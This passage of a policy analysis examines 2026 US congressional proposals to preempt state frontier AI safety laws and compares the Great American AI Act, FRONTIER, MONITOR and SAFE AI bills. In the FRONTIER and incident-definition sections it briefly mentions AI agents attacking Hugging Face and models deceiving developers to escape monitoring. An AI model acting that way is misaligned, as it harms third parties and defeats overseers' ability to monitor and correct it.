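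The proposed ban covered nearly all state AI laws, so groups with different concerns opposed it. Many Republicans dislike Washington telling states what to do and distrust large technology companies. Democrats were more worried about discrimination, privacy and workers. Parents' groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots, and governors of both parties had signed laws on sexual deepfakes.

A narrower ban on state AI laws might divide its opponents. If Congress preempted only rules on catastrophic risk and left child safety to the states, a governor who cares mainly about chatbots would lose nothing. Blackburn's proposal follows this approach.

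Advocacy groups, at least, had not divided by September 2026. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), organisations including Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Encode and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies asked for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They urged Congress to set a strong minimum that states could exceed, and not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The letter cited the summer's incidents, so groups that began with children's safety were by then also defending states' power to regulate frontier models.

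### The coalition for preemption

The White House, Cruz and the House Republican leadership have led the push for preemption. OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the main technology trade groups have asked for one national standard in some form. Some also fund campaigns for candidates who agree.

Supporters of federal preemption disagree about what should replace state laws. Some want a national law that sets federal duties, while the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state laws with nothing. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who has led on the subject in the House, moved from supporting the moratorium to writing a bill with audits, incident reports and emergency orders.

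Events also changed the administration's position. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. By October the administration had created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. In early December the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Illinois does not require an audit until 2028. The administration wants audits sooner than any state does, so it can hardly argue that auditing is too burdensome, though it can still argue that only the federal government should require it.

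### Is there a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption mainly argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a summary of Obernolte's July 2026 bill gives avoiding a patchwork of state regulations as a reason for national standards.

By the end of 2026 there were only three state laws on frontier safety, and they were similar enough that a developer could use one safety framework for all of them. In July 2025, before any of these laws passed, the Carnegie Endowment found that bills in California, New York and Michigan all required large developers to publish safety and security protocols with similar contents.

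Companies can manage the remaining differences, such as those in reporting deadlines and registration. Only Illinois's audit is likely to be expensive, and most of the federal bills discussed below would not spare companies that cost, because they also require outside checks.

No good estimate of the combined cost exists. Suppose it were $10 million a year, which seems high for two or three teams of lawyers and an auditor. That would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. The larger figures that opponents quote are for broader laws.

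The argument is stronger for other AI laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, on the Great American AI Act, gives the example of California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. A startup therefore has the same duty as OpenAI. If twenty states each required a different summary, small firms would have a serious problem.

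The argument for federal override may also become stronger for frontier laws. California's AB 1 and Michigan's bill each define the companies they cover in their own way. If both passed while New York and Illinois kept their current texts, a company could be a large developer in one state but not in another, and two states might each assign evaluators to the same model. An order from one state to suspend a model would matter even more, since a company can hardly stop training it for California alone.

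Federal preemption can prevent a patchwork of state laws, but so can states copying each other, as they have mostly done so far. The patchwork argument also supports a strict national standard as much as a weak one.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within hours.

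For three years after enactment, the draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate models once companies deploy them, including through laws on companion chatbots. They could also still enforce general laws on matters such as civil rights, consumer privacy and product liability.

The FAQ from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and AB 2013 and part of another California law as ones it would preempt. The difference is smaller than these labels imply. The draft copies many of the state requirements into federal law, but DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that the state statutes themselves could still lose their force. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules and receive developers' confidential reports.

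In return, developers everywhere would face requirements that go beyond the state laws in some ways. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license private assessors to judge whether each large developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Illinois does not require its auditors to make that judgment. CAISI's authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

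The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is wider than the states' because it does not require anyone to have been hurt. It is also narrower because it leaves out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, as the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) points out in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. FPF is the think tank that helped the multistate group of legislators.

Safety advocates disagreed about whether this was a good trade. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but said its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. In a Roll Call story, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

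### The FRONTIER Act, before and after November

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier part of the draft over seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting.

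It is unclear what would happen to existing state laws. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws, which suggests that SB 53 might survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the preemption clause as aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A court would have to read the bill's full text closely to settle the point.

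This version covered fewer subjects than the June draft, but the summary mentions no expiry date. A state that wanted stricter audits in 2035 would apparently still have to ask Congress.

The July bill had much stronger enforcement than any state law. The fine could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Developers would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. That requirement would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which SB 53 may not have covered.

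It also defined large developers differently, as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue and $3 billion in such spending has only light duties under the state laws but would have had a full set under this bill. The reverse would be true for a company with $600 million in revenue and $400 million in such spending.

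If Congress had passed the July bill that summer, the public would have had better protection than the three states provide. The drawback would have come later, when a state wanted to respond to something Congress had not foreseen. State bills changed completely between 2024 and 2026, while in Congress, 11 AI bills had left committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

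Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. According to Hashim and colleagues, it no longer preempts stronger state laws. It would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not sponsoring the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking. His absence suggests that preemption was part of what Republicans wanted from the bill, but other changes may have mattered too.

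### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two other proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, which no state law does. Independent organisations would test the models.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep meaningful human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Most of this would start 18 months after enactment, a delay Hashim considers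 the bill's biggest problem.

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, which the White House had stopped her state from doing nine months earlier.

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Main federal power or duty | Could states keep stricter frontier laws? |
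|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | discussion draft | licensed assessors judge how well large developers limit risk | no, for three years, if they regulate development |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | introduced | emergency orders to suspend a model | no new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | summary published | power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | yes |
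| MONITOR Act | announced by its sponsor | approval before release | yes |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government evaluators, safety standards and limits on capability growth | yes |

Suppose California enacts AB 1 in 2027. Under the Great American AI Act, the state probably could not make developers assess a model before using it internally, because that is a rule about development. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the state would probably lose AB 1's one-hour deadline for reporting some incidents, and perhaps its state-assigned evaluators. The three areas that the July bill reserved for Congress do not include the power to suspend a model, though a developer would surely argue that a state suspension power interferes with the federal one. Under the other three proposals, AB 1 would stand unless a company could show that the law conflicted with a federal duty.

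### What Congress might do next

All these bills expire on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and sponsors will have to introduce them again. In October, Democrats worried that Republicans would push through their own bill before the current Congress ended, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). One candidate was a bill that Senate majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were reportedly negotiating, but they seemed far from a deal.

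Democrats will control both chambers in January, which makes a broad moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 very unlikely. But they can't pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any federal frontier AI law before 2029 will therefore need substantial Republican support, and many Republicans want preemption.

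A likely compromise would combine strict federal rules with limits on state laws. Senate negotiators were already considering one in September. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The first two provisions resemble those in the vetoed SB 1047. State legislators who could not get such rules past their own governors may have to decide whether to accept them from Congress if that means they can no longer write their own.
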